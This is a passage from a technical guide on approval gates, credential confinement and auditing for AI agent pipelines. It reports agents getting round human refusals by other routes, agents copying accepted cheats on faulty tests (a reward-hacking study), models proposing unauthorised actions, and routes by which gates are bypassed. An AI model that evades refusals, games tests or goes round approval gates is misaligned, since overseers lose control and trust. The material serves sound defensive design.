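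| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from showing people the exact action, the limits and the history together. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. For the column plan, the prompt "run migration 14" is much weaker than "permanently deletes `legacy_rate`; nobody has confirmed that billing does not read it".

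An agent may also get around a refusal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. A refusal should therefore apply to the promotion itself, not just to the command the agent proposed.

Rules that approve actions in advance avoid repeated prompts, but people tend to write them too broadly. Anthropic reports that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover everything run through a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode therefore ignores such rules.

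Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found the opposite problem among people without a software background. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on each action individually. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, such as spending money and deleting things. The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided each time.

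The rules were rarely the cause of the unrequested actions that went ahead, since participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Yan added some participants only to the rules group, so the comparison is not fully random, but an "ask" rule still settles nothing in advance. The categories were also broader than the task. For example, spending money covered both a ride the user had requested and an airport lounge pass nobody had.

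### When a faulty check becomes a precedent

Fatigue doesn't affect deterministic checks, but they establish only what someone has specified. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) notes that a passing run of automated tests shows that the code builds and passes the existing tests. Those tests may still be insufficient, and the change may be one that nobody wanted.

A wrong result from a check can spread among agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and could be passed only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. With one model, 94% of agents cheated after a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Agents also cheated without an example to copy. When their instructions added that code passing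 the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone with an empty record cheated, apparently taking this statement about the check as permission. Without that sentence, four of 68 agents working in teams, also with an empty record, cheated.

Rejecting the cheat afterwards only partly solved the problem. A model reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record also cheated. With a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

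All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages may not carry over to plans and deployments. They are still a reason to review work before other agents can read it. If the coding agent in the column example can see that the gate once accepted a migration without billing's answer, it may treat that as the standard. In that case, whoever corrects the label should also remove that migration from what agents read, but keep it in the audit log.

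### Review capacity

Even careful approvers run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

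| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

*The Responsibility Vacuum* offers an explanation based on how fast decisions arrive compared with how fast a person can properly verify them. Once the ratio of these rates exceeds a threshold, which depends on the organisation, Romanchuk and Bondar expect review to become a ritual in which the approver still has authority but no longer understands the change, while the log looks the same as before. They add that more automated checks can make this worse, because a reviewer short of time will look at the passing checks and not at the code.

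They describe the shift as abrupt but offer no measurements. In the company's figures, it looks more gradual. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while roughly doubling the number approved without comment. This is consistent with reviewers spreading a fixed amount of real attention over more work.

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. Much of the lost review may have been unnecessary, or the harm may take longer to appear. He and colleagues caution that many defects and maintenance problems don't lead to reverts. They recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, so that this doesn't depend on the review backlog.

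### Spending attention by reversibility and reach

Suppose a company's pipelines request 60 promotions a day, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing all of them takes ten hours, more than one person's working day. If nine are irreversible, reviewing only those takes 90 minutes.

Reach, meaning how many people and systems a mistake would affect, should also influence the choice of approver:

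| | Small reach | Large reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Standing rule and deterministic checks | The same, plus a model reviewer and a gradual release |
| Irreversible | One person with authority | Two people, including one from an affected team |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable order for the checks. Rules that forbid an action come first, then rules that allow it, and a person decides any remaining cases. Claude Code's auto mode works similarly. It allows file reads and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier, because reads change nothing and version control can undo the edits.

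In GitLab's three-release method, only the second release, which drops the column, is irreversible. When accepting the plan, the owner could approve a rule covering the first and third scripts, and save the ten-minute review for the second. Sharing a confidential file is also irreversible once an outsider has read it, and a commit that deploys automatically is only as reversible as the deployment.

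Irreversible steps may be rare. Cosmic, a software company, reports that an Anthropic analysis found only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. A promotion usually matters more than a single action, so it is more cautious to assume that nine in 60 promotions are irreversible.

The other 51 promotions then go ahead without a person reading them. They rest on:

- **Correct sorting.** Yan also tested a model that classified tools by their consequences. Rules against a category failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged in it. At that rate, at least one of the nine irreversible promotions would skip review on a typical day. Software should sort by the actual tool and target, never by the proposing agent's description, and treat unclear cases as irreversible.
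- **Sound standing rules.** Someone with authority has to have accepted each class of change, with limits on its scope and an expiry date.
- **Checks that test the right conditions.** A passing test on the wrong database protects nobody.
- **A way back that works in time.** Someone has to notice the fault while the backup still exists, and the restore procedure has to work.

If 2% of the 51 are faulty, that is about one fault a day. If the checks and the model reviewer catch half, the company will still have to find and undo one every two days.

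Having someone glance at the 51 as well would catch little and could dull the reviewer's attention for the nine that matter. It would take only 14 minutes at the 16 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent on the shortest prompt, but those volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests, and the Anthropic testers' refusals fell to about 5% after 50 prompts.

Romanchuk and Bondar suggest assigning responsibility for whole batches when nobody can examine each decision. The approval record for the 51 should list the standing rule and the person who is responsible for it. Listing someone who clicked "approve" without reading would record a review that never took place.

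## Enforcing approval at the moment of commit or deployment

Suppose the database owner rejects a migration in a chat window, and the chat software logs the decision. If the release agent has the password for the production database, it can still run the migration, because nothing between the agent and the database checks the log. The rejection works only if the agent obeys it. Approvals have the same weakness, because the agent can run a different script from the one the owner approved.

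*Guarded Commits* traces this gap to a change in who holds the credentials. When people merged code themselves, the person who approved a merge on GitHub usually also performed it from their own login session. Now an agent may hold the merge credential while the reviewer reads the change in another program. A log doesn't solve this, because it records past events and doesn't authorise the next one. An entry such as "Alice approved" also omits which version she approved and under which policy.

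### Credential confinement

Under credential confinement, only a checking component holds the credential for a consequential action, so agents can ask it to act but can't perform the action themselves. In the column example, the release agent would have no database password. It would submit the script to a gate, which would check for the owner's approval before running it.

*Guarded Commits* describes three ways to enforce approval, which a company can combine. The system can issue a short-lived token for one action on one exact version and give it only to the gate. The network can prevent agents from reaching the database or the merge interface except through a proxy that checks approvals. Or the agent can run in a sandbox that hides the credential and offers a single function for requesting the action.

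Many coding agents can reach the user's own credentials. Claude Code and Cursor, for example, restrict access to files and the network, but their terminal tools can typically use those credentials. An approval gate added to such a setup protects the database only if the agent's changes go through the gate.

Google has used a form of credential confinement on a large scale. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how it works on Borg, the system that runs the company's internal services. A job needs a cryptographic certificate to get data from other services. Borg issues the certificate only after checking the job against the service's policy, even if the person or program requesting the deployment has permission to deploy. By default, both the code and its configuration must come from the company's reviewed repository, so nobody can change a command-line argument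 without review.

### How Guarded Commits checks an approval

The *Guarded Commits* design adds an append-only ledger, a record that components can extend but not alter. A guarded action goes through these steps:

1. A transaction manager opens a transaction for the action. It fixes the policy version that applies and notes how far the ledger extends at that moment.
2. A validator examines the diagram of workflow steps that lead to the action. It confirms that every route passes an approval step of the right kind.
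3. The reviewer sees a fixed set of evidence, such as the code change and the test results, and approves, edits or rejects. The ledger stores the decision with that evidence, the reviewer's identity and the policy version.
4. An agent requests the action. The gate compares the request with the ledger and acts only if all four conditions in the table hold.

| Condition | What the gate checks | A failure it would catch |
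|---|---|---|
| Path coverage | The route the workflow took includes an approval step that counts for that route | An "urgent fix" route reaches production without the owner |
| Pinned policy | The decision used the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start | An agent presents an approval from before the company required billing's consent |
| Exact identity | The item about to take effect has the digest that the reviewer approved | The planner changes the plan after approval |
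| Valid reuse | A reused decision comes from a matching context, and the reviewer's authority is still valid | An agent cites last month's approval for a similar column |

The workflow software reports which route it took, so a language model's claim that the owner approved can't satisfy the first condition. Reusing an approval always creates a new ledger entry that points to the original human decision or an authorised rule. That entry can't itself be reused, which prevents a chain of approvals from drifting from what a person decided.

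The transaction manager, the validator, the gate and the ledger service form the trusted base. An attacker who controls the agent can block actions but can't forge an approval, as long as the credential is confined. If the attacker controls any part of the trusted base, they can defeat the guarantee.

### Plan versions 1 and 2

*Guarded Commits* applies these checks to irreversible actions, but the identity check also works for promoting a plan. The owner approves version 1 of the column plan, which spreads the removal over three releases and has a digest beginning `7c1e`. The planner then combines the first two releases to save time, producing version 2, whose digest begins `b52d`.

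When the coding agent asks to commit a script under version 2, the gate refuses because it finds an approval only for `7c1e`. The refusal doesn't depend on what changed. Version 2 drops the column while running processes may still read it, but the gate would also refuse if the planner had only corrected a spelling mistake.

The owner now reviews version 2 and edits it, moving the drop back into its own release. The result is version 3, and the ledger records the edit as three digests:

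(digest of version 2, digest of the edit, digest of version 3)

Before storing this entry, software applies the edit to version 2 and confirms that the result is version 3.

| What the agent submits | Decision on record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Approval of version 1 | Accepted |
| Version 2 | Approval of version 1 | Refused |
| Version 3, as the owner edited it | Edit of version 2 into version 3 | Accepted |
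| Version 3, after the planner rewords a step | Edit of version 2 into version 3 | Refused |

A comment such as "separate the drop again, then go ahead" would not work as an approval here, because the planner has not yet written the version the comment refers to, so there is no digest to record. The owner has to make the edit or look at the planner's revision.

### The replay of 271,035 past decisions

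The researchers tested the design by converting public records of human decisions into its format. They used 33,056 pull requests written by coding agents, 236,532 machine-translated passages from Wikimedia's translation tool and 1,447 records of people using a writing assistant. All 252,386 records that contained the approved text or code reproduced its digest.

They also calculated how many reviews the system could have skipped and how often its decision would have differed from the person's. In the table, "reuse" means applying an earlier decision to a matching context. "Rules" adds two automatic approvals, one for pull requests that change only documentation and one for short, low-risk translations.

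| Records | Skipped: reuse | Different decision: reuse | Skipped: reuse and rules | Different decision: reuse and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The percentages of decisions that differed are calculated over all records, including those a person still reviewed. Reusing decisions saves almost nothing for code, because an identical change rarely comes up twice. For writing suggestions, about 38% of the reused decisions differed from the writer's own. The system matched cases by the preceding text and the prompt, and this evidently left out something that mattered to the writer.

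The translation rule did worse. It checked length, glossary terms and structure, but about 63% of the additional reviews it skipped had ended in a different decision. In some of those reviews, people had smoothed awkward phrasing or reordered phrases, which the rule did not check for. A different decision doesn't necessarily mean there was an error, since an editor may change an acceptable translation.

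The replay provides no evidence about whether the gate would stop an agent, because it used no live pipeline and no agent tried to get past the gate. The records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the researchers invented credentials to test the authority check. The validator correctly judged 999 artificial workflow diagrams, which shows that it detects the kinds of missing or wrong approval steps the researchers planted. The researchers did not compare the design with GitHub's existing protections.

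### Which files an approval has to cover

The identity check protects only the files whose digests the approval includes. Suppose the owner approves `drop_column.py`, which reads the column's name from a settings file. If someone then changes the setting from `legacy_rate` to `current_rate`, the script's digest stays the same and the gate lets the script delete the wrong column.

Hossen (2026) measured how often files that an approved operation reads change while the approved file itself does not, using 20 public repositories (*When the Approved File Is Unchanged*). Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed a file that the approved operation would read, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. These were ordinary changes by developers, with no attacker involved. Hossen chose repositories in which one file relies on others, so the share would be lower in a collection that included self-contained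 scripts.

Hossen calls an approval sound if it covers every repository file that the run is configured to read, and exact if it covers those files and no others. Approving a whole commit and running exactly that commit is sound, but any later edit ends the approval. An approval that covered only the files the run is configured to read would have needed renewal at about one commit in ten.

Agents sometimes omit files when asked to list them. When Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to list those files, the lists were complete in 59 of 62 runs. In two of the other three, the agent described a deployment by Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from configuration files, but listed none of the Terraform files. Nothing in the record would have revealed the omission. The gate should therefore calculate the digest itself and take the list from the deployment tool's record of its inputs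 or from a list the team maintains.

### Stale approvals and approvals used twice

An approval can also become invalid even if no files change, for example if the owner cancels the project. *HGC* (2026) therefore separates approving an action from sending it. Approval creates a right to send one specific request at most once. Immediately before sending, the system rechecks the authority and the approval, looks for unresolved holds, and permanently uses up the right. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) uses a similar one-time right, which a retry cannot reuse and which becomes invalid if the target, the value or the relevant state changes.

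Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Effect*, set out the conditions in more detail and built them into a system called WTB. Where *Guarded Commits* checks a decision against the policy fixed at the start, WTB also checks whether the permissions behind the work are still valid when it takes effect. Its rule for a new action is:

Admit = Fresh AND MaterialChainMatches AND ApprovalMatches AND Unconsumed

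| Term | What it requires in the column example |
|---|---|
| Fresh | The script comes from the coding agent's current, completed attempt, and every contributor has kept their permission since |
| MaterialChainMatches | The recorded contributions lead to exactly this version of the script |
| ApprovalMatches | The owner approved this version from these contributors |
| Unconsumed | Nobody has used this approval before |

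WTB gives each permission a generation number to detect revocations. If the owner revokes the coding agent's access on Monday because of a fault and restores it on Tuesday, a gate that checks only current access would accept a script from before the revocation. WTB rejects the script because the generation number has changed.

WTB also distinguishes versions with identical contents. If the planner abandoned version 2 and resubmitted the exact text of version 1 as a new version, a digest comparison would accept it, but WTB would request the owner's approval again because circumstances may have changed.

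Single-use approvals create a difficulty when a network fails. The gate may send a payment and lose the connection before the reply arrives, without knowing whether the payment went through. WTB handles this as follows:

1. In one database transaction, it checks the four conditions, marks the approval as used and reserves a unique key for the payment.
2. It sends the payment with the key. The receiving system checks that the authority is current and makes at most one payment per key.
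3. If no reply arrives, WTB asks the receiving system about the key. If the payment went through, WTB collects the receipt. If it did not, WTB checks the permissions again and retries with the same key. If the receiving system can't tell, the payment stays pending.

The receiving system has to support such keys and be able to look them up. *Guarded Commits* depends on similar support, because its gate retries a failed call with a key derived from the approval. Without this support, the safer design is to leave the action pending until a person has checked whether it happened.

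### Removing one check at a time

Li and colleagues tested WTB in 20 designed situations, such as a repeated request or a revoked permission. They ran each one with three agent systems and two databases, making 120 cases, 60 of them legitimate. The complete system handled all 120 correctly. They then removed one check at a time.

| Check removed | Unsafe actions | Legitimate cases handled correctly | What went wrong |
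|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 of 60 | Nothing |
| Link to the current attempt | 12 | 60 of 60 | Results from superseded attempts took effect |
| Generation number | 6 | 60 of 60 | Work passed after its permission was revoked and restored |
| Single use | 12 | 48 of 60 | Repeated requests took effect twice |
| Sorting out late or conflicting status reports | 6 | 48 of 60 | Contradictory reports counted as success, and late ones cancelled valid work |
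| Recovery after a lost response | 0 | 54 of 60 | The system could not confirm completed actions |

Each check stopped a fault that the others missed. The counts don't show how often these faults occur in practice, because each designed situation appears six times.

In another test, the researchers changed a permission while an agent was working. WTB and two other complete designs blocked the result in all 12 runs where the change affected the work and allowed it in all 12 runs where the change was unrelated, so they were not simply blocking every result.

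Another experiment tested whether the gate could correct a model's bad decisions. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano each decided whether to publish in 16 situations, half of them unauthorised. Given the relevant permissions as a structured record, the models made six unsafe proposals in total. WTB, given the same saved answers, blocked all six and carried out the 12 valid proposals. In the other four authorised situations, the model had not made a usable proposal, which a gate can't fix.

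The format of the record affected the two models in opposite ways. When the facts were given as raw receipts, DeepSeek made unsafe proposals in all eight unauthorised situations and GPT-5.4 Nano in one. When the same facts were given as a structured record, GPT-5.4 Nano made unsafe proposals in six and DeepSeek in none, though DeepSeek gave no usable decision in seven of the eight. Presenting authority more clearly to a model is therefore a poor substitute for checking it at commit or deployment.

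WTB's advantage over other designs disappeared once they had the same checks. In their original forms, CONTINUITY passed 44 of 56 tests, the source-anchored policy from MasDrift passed 28, and a design based on Git's storage passed 36. With the missing checks added, all three passed all 56, as WTB did. A team can therefore add the four conditions to the system it already has.

In its developers' own tests, WTB was easier for a coding agent to connect to an application than the other designs. The agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash, completed 176 of 210 integration tasks with WTB and 103 to 121 with the others. The hardest task was tying an approval to an exact version, which the agent did in 19 of 30 attempts with WTB and in at most seven with any other design. People should review and test a gate that an agent has connected, since the agent failed at this task 11 times in 30 even with WTB.

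### What existing tools cover

Most companies will begin with the controls in their current software. The table compares three common ones.

| Control | What an approval covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Branch protection on GitHub | The set of code changes, if the team turns on the right setting | The evidence the reviewer saw, and whatever happens after the merge |
| Required reviewers on a GitHub deployment environment | One job, which then receives the environment's credentials | What the job does with them, and any files it fetches after the approval |
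| Signed builds in Google Cloud | The exact packaged software | Whether a person approved its release, and the settings it runs with |

Branch protection lets a team require reviews and tests before a merge. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that records the changes a reviewer approved, then cancels the approval and requires a new one if the proposed changes later differ. Another setting keeps old approvals as long as someone other than the last contributor approves the latest changes. GitHub considers cancellation safer if a team worries about unapproved content being added to an approved pull request.

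Some other defaults are permissive. Administrators are exempt from the rules, and a required check counts as passed if the system skips it. Any person or program with write access can set a check's result unless the team specifies which application must supply it. Without this restriction, a coding agent with that access could mark the "owner approved" check as successful.

A deployment environment, such as "production", comes closer to confining credentials. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that a job can't read the environment's credentials until a required reviewer approves the job. A team can list up to six reviewers, but one approval is enough, so this setting alone can't require approval from both the owner and billing. Administrators can bypass this review by default, and preventing people from approving their own deployments is optional. On the Free, Pro and Team plans,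 required reviewers work only in public repositories.

GitHub also warns that a company's own machines don't isolate these jobs from one another, so credentials stored in an environment need as much protection there as any others. After approval, the job receives all the environment's credentials, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. Hossen points out that if the job fetches "the main branch" instead of a specific commit, it runs whatever that branch contains at the time of the fetch.

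Google Cloud's Binary Authorization checks container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, when someone deploys them. According to Google Cloud's *Key concepts*, a person or an automated process signs the image's digest, and Binary Authorization verifies the signature before the image can run. What the signature means depends on who holds the key. In the standard setup in Google Cloud's *Securing image deployments to Cloud Run and Google Kubernetes Engine*, it shows that Google's build service produced the image, not that the owner approved its release. The digest also doesn't cover arguments supplied when the image starts, so an approved migration tool that takes a column's name as an argument could delete a column other than the one approved.

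For the column example, a team could store the database credential in a GitHub environment used only for migrations and make the owner its sole reviewer. The team would also turn off the administrator bypass and have the migration job fetch the exact commit that the owner approved. Software would also have to check billing's confirmation. This setup would cover most of what the example needs, but not recovery after a lost response or a fixed record of the evidence the owner saw.

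### Accidental ways round the gate

An approval gate can fail even when no one is trying to bypass it. Google gives the example of a well-meaning engineer who builds software from code that includes unreviewed changes. The table lists other ways a gate can fail, most of which result from settings that GitHub and Google Cloud document.

| Route | How it arises | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Second interface | The agent's login for reading tables also allows changes | The table's structure changes with no matching entry at the gate |
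| Merge that deploys | The deployment workflow starts whenever code reaches the main branch | A deployment has only a code review behind it |
| Misspelt environment | A workflow names an environment that doesn't exist | A new environment without rules appears |
| Administrator's account | The agent runs under an exempt login | A merge lacks the required review |
| Skipped test | A required test never runs | The list of tests shows "skipped" |
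| Missing deployment record | A job uses production credentials with record-keeping turned off | A workflow run has no entry in the deployment history |
| Trial mode | The team never switches from logging violations to blocking them | The audit log contains "dry run" entries |
| Unavailable checker | The system lets software through when the gate doesn't respond | The audit log contains "fail open" entries |
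| Copied emergency label | Someone reuses a configuration file from an earlier incident | The log shows an emergency override with no emergency |

A team can easily set up GitHub so that merging a change also deploys it, because a push to the main branch is one of the most common deployment triggers. If the team also lets GitHub merge automatically, a deployment can start as soon as the last test passes, with nobody present.

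GitHub's *About environments*, an older help page, explains that GitHub creates a missing environment with no rules and no credentials. If a misspelt name causes this, the deployment fails harmlessly when the database password exists only in the correct environment, but succeeds if someone also stored the password where every job can read it.

The last three routes leave distinct audit log entries, which Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* describes. A second interface is harder to notice because the action never passes through the gate. Before relying on a gate, the team should list every credential that could produce the same effect, then log in to a test system as the agent and try each one.

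### Delay and false blocks

The software checks are fast. *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes a signature check that Block, a payments company, runs before starting any container, with a limit of 10 seconds for all the images in a request. Waiting for a person to approve takes much longer. On GitHub, an unapproved job fails after 30 days, and by then the evidence behind the request may also be out of date.

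Tying approvals to too many files adds to the wait. If a team makes 30 commits a day, approvals tied to the whole repository expire 30 times. At Hossen's average rate, approvals tied only to the relevant files would expire about three times. Fewer prompts would also reduce the fatigue that Anthropic found in its testers.

A gate can also refuse legitimate work because one of its own dependencies has failed. Block separates temporary faults, such as a network timeout, from lasting ones, such as a missing signature. It caches lasting results for an hour to avoid repeating the same checks, but doesn't cache temporary faults, so a retry can succeed. But if a team signs an image just after it is refused, the gate could keep refusing it for the rest of the hour. A cached approval could also remain in effect after the approval is withdrawn, so a gate for irreversible actions should run a new check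 every time.

Someone also has to decide what happens when the gate is unavailable. Google Cloud's Kubernetes service lets the software run and logs the event. Block's check normally stops it from running, except in namespaces that the cluster depends on. Refusing the change is better when it drops a column, because leaving an unused column in place for another day does almost no harm, but it may be the wrong choice for a fix that restores a failed payment service.

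### Emergency changes

Without an official way to make urgent changes, engineers will keep spare credentials, which create the second interface that confinement is meant to remove. Google lets developers override its internal check during an outage if they give a reason. The system logs a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team responsible for the service. At least once a day, a process checks for jobs that don't meet current policy, including those deployed through an override.

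The public version of the override is easier to trigger. In Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, it is a label in the file that describes what to run. The system always logs its use, but an agent that writes such files could add the label, perhaps after seeing it in an error message or an old example. A separate rule should reject the label unless a named person submitted the file, and every use should send an alert.

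Approving fixes for likely emergencies in advance reduces the need for overrides. When the owner approves the script that drops `legacy_rate`, they can also approve the exact script that restores the column and its values from a backup. If billing then fails at night, the engineer on duty can run the restore script through the gate without waking the owner or borrowing a password.

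## Auditing the pipeline for unapproved changes

A gate has no record of a change that bypassed it. If the release agent in the column example used a spare database password to delete the column, the approval ledger would show nothing wrong. An audit should therefore start with what changed in the outside world and then check whether anyone approved it.

### Working back from the effects

The claim "people approve our deployments" is too vague to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a test from financial auditing. A claim is auditable if someone has settled four things before looking at any evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the column pipeline, the claim might be that, under version 3 of the deployment policy, the database owner approved the exact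 script behind every November change to the production database's structure.

The audit then has five steps:

1. List every external effect, using the system that received it. The database has its own history of structural changes, the mail gateway has a list of deliveries, and the bank has a list of payments.
2. Look for an approval record behind each effect, in a store that the agents can't write to.
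3. Check the version, approver, policy and time in each record.
4. Compare in the other direction, looking for entries in the agents' logs that have no matching effect.
5. Look for promotions that have had no external effect yet.

The third step catches approvals that exist but don't cover what happened.

| Check | What has to match | A failure in the column example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The digest of the script that ran and the digest in the record | The planner merged two releases after the owner's approval |
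| Approver | The person named and the list of people with authority on that date | A colleague approved the script while the owner was away |
| Policy | The evidence in the record and the policy in force | The policy had begun to require billing's consent a week earlier |
| Time | An approval before the effect, and still valid | The owner approved the script the morning after it ran |

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim. The claim is contradicted if authentic records show even one violation. It is supported only if the auditor can show that the records captured every action and that each action conformed. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

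An invented law-firm case in the same work shows the difference. The firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a click on "confirm" in a chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of a permission for that email, which contradicts the firm's claim. For another, the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The permission may have existed, so the auditor reports the lost log as a record-keeping fault and leaves open whether the email was approved. Finally, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. People share the account, so nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth. Giving each agent its own login would have settled that question.

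### What a signed log cannot show

Many logs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digest of the one before, so that editing an old entry breaks every later link. A signature shows who wrote the entries. Whoever runs the log could still rebuild and re-sign the whole chain, unless another party holds a checkpoint, which is a copy of an earlier digest.

Even with a checkpoint, the chain covers only the events that somebody recorded. Zhao proves this much as Zheng and Yang proved their result about missing fields, by comparing two possible histories. In the first, an agent takes actions *a* and *b*, both approved. In the second, it also takes an unapproved action *c* and doesn't log it:

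log(*a*, *b*) = log(*a*, *b*, *c*), if the agent omits *c*

An auditor who reads only this log therefore can't honestly report that every action had approval. An experiment by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, is consistent with the proof. They injected 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

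The proof holds only if the second record is accurate and the audited team can't change it. In a small company, one administrator may run the agents, the database and the logs, and so may be able to change both records. Sending a copy of the database's change history to storage controlled by another team, where nobody can delete it before a set date, would restore some of the independence.

### An audit of 400 deployments

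Suppose the production platform lists 400 deployments in a quarter, and software compares each with the approval ledger.

| Result | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Version, approver, policy and time all match | 388 | 97% |
| The owner approved a different version | 7 | 1.75% |
| No approval record | 5 | 1.25% |

Twelve of the 400 (3%) are unapproved. If the seven went through the gate, the gate may be comparing file names instead of digests, or somebody may be able to edit scripts between the check and the run. The five with no record suggest a route that avoids the gate, such as a second login, and the auditor should find out which account made each change.

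The 3% figure depends on the ledger being complete. If the ledger was offline during the hour when three of the five deployments ran, the auditor can't determine whether those three were violations and can establish only nine (2.25%). Either figure contradicts a claim that the owner approved everything.

The owner should then review all 12 changes and decide whether to keep or reverse each one. Keeping a change requires a new record with the current date. That record authorises the change from then on, but the deployment still counts as unapproved in the audit.

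### Why small samples mislead

Auditors often check a sample when they can't check everything. If a share *p* of deployments is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one bad deployment is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of deployments contain an unapproved change, an auditor who checks a random sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of 299 deployments (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up).

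| Share that is bad | Chance that a sample of 50 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 3% | 78% | 99 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

These figures are for a sample that is a small part of a large total. If exactly four of 400 deployments are bad, a sample of 211 is enough, but that is still more than half of the deployments.

Software can compare digests, dates and names for all 400, so the team has little reason to sample for those checks. People's time is better spent on checks that software can't do, such as finding out whether the owner saw the billing note before approving the plan. The team could manually review every irreversible change and a random sample of the rest.

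### Promotions that have had no effect yet

An audit that starts from effects will miss unapproved plans that nobody has carried out. These are the easiest failures to correct, because withdrawing a plan takes less work than restoring a column. To find them, software should list every work product whose label permits more than a draft does, and look for the decision that justified the label. It should also list the work products that agents have used. In the column example, the planner's steps had no "accepted" label to check, but the coding agent's task record would show that it was writing a script from them.

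Conformance checking can find such cases by comparing recorded sequences of events with the permitted ones. It comes from process mining, which uses event logs to study how an organisation's work actually proceeds. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes its two inputs as a log divided into traces, one for each case, and a model of the intended process. The output shows where each trace departs from the model. According to *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026), a conforming run includes every required operation and no forbidden ones.

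The main techniques are checking individual rules, replaying the events through the model, and alignment, which *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) calls the state of the art. An alignment pairs each recorded event with a permitted step and leaves a gap where it can't. For a simplified version of the column example with a single release, it looks like this:

| Recorded event | Permitted step | Result |
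|---|---|---|
| Analyst writes the draft | Write the draft | Match |
| Planner writes the steps | Write the proposed plan | Match |
| None | Billing confirms | Missing |
| None | Owner accepts the plan | Missing |
| Coding agent commits the script | Commit the script | Match |
| None | Owner approves the script | Missing |
| Release agent runs the script | Deploy | Match |

*A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) calls a match a synchronous move and a missing step a model move. A log move is an event that the model doesn't permit at that point, such as an edit to the script after approval. The software looks for the alignment with the fewest model and log moves.

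Tools often turn the result into a fitness score. One common formula divides the number of gaps by the worst possible number, which is the recorded events plus the steps in the shortest permitted run:

fitness = 1 − 3 ÷ (4 + 7) = 0.73

This run scored 73% even though nobody approved anything in it, so an audit should report each missing approval separately instead of averaging it with the routine steps that took place.

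*AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to agents by treating their tool calls as events. In its example, an agent answers a question about code correctly in two runs but searches the files in only one. Both answers would pass a test, so only the recorded events distinguish the runs. The same check would show whether anyone searched billing's code before the pipeline recorded that billing doesn't read the column.

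Assembling the trace is the hard part. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents share a decision, no single log captures all of it. Each component therefore has to store the same case identifier with its events, and the handoff software should attach that identifier, just as it attaches the reference to the owner's request. Many companies already collect traces of requests passing between their services, and *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* uses such traces as its event log.

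### MATRIX: the same outcome with different evidence

MATRIX, a system from August 2026, keeps the records needed to audit a pipeline for unapproved changes. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) divides these records into three kinds of provenance. Decision provenance identifies the policies and facts that justified an action. Execution provenance connects each task to evidence that someone other than the agent can check. Change provenance shows which earlier work depends on a policy or fact that has since changed. MATRIX stores these records in an append-only log. Language models interpret documents and propose plans, while ordinary software enforces the rules.

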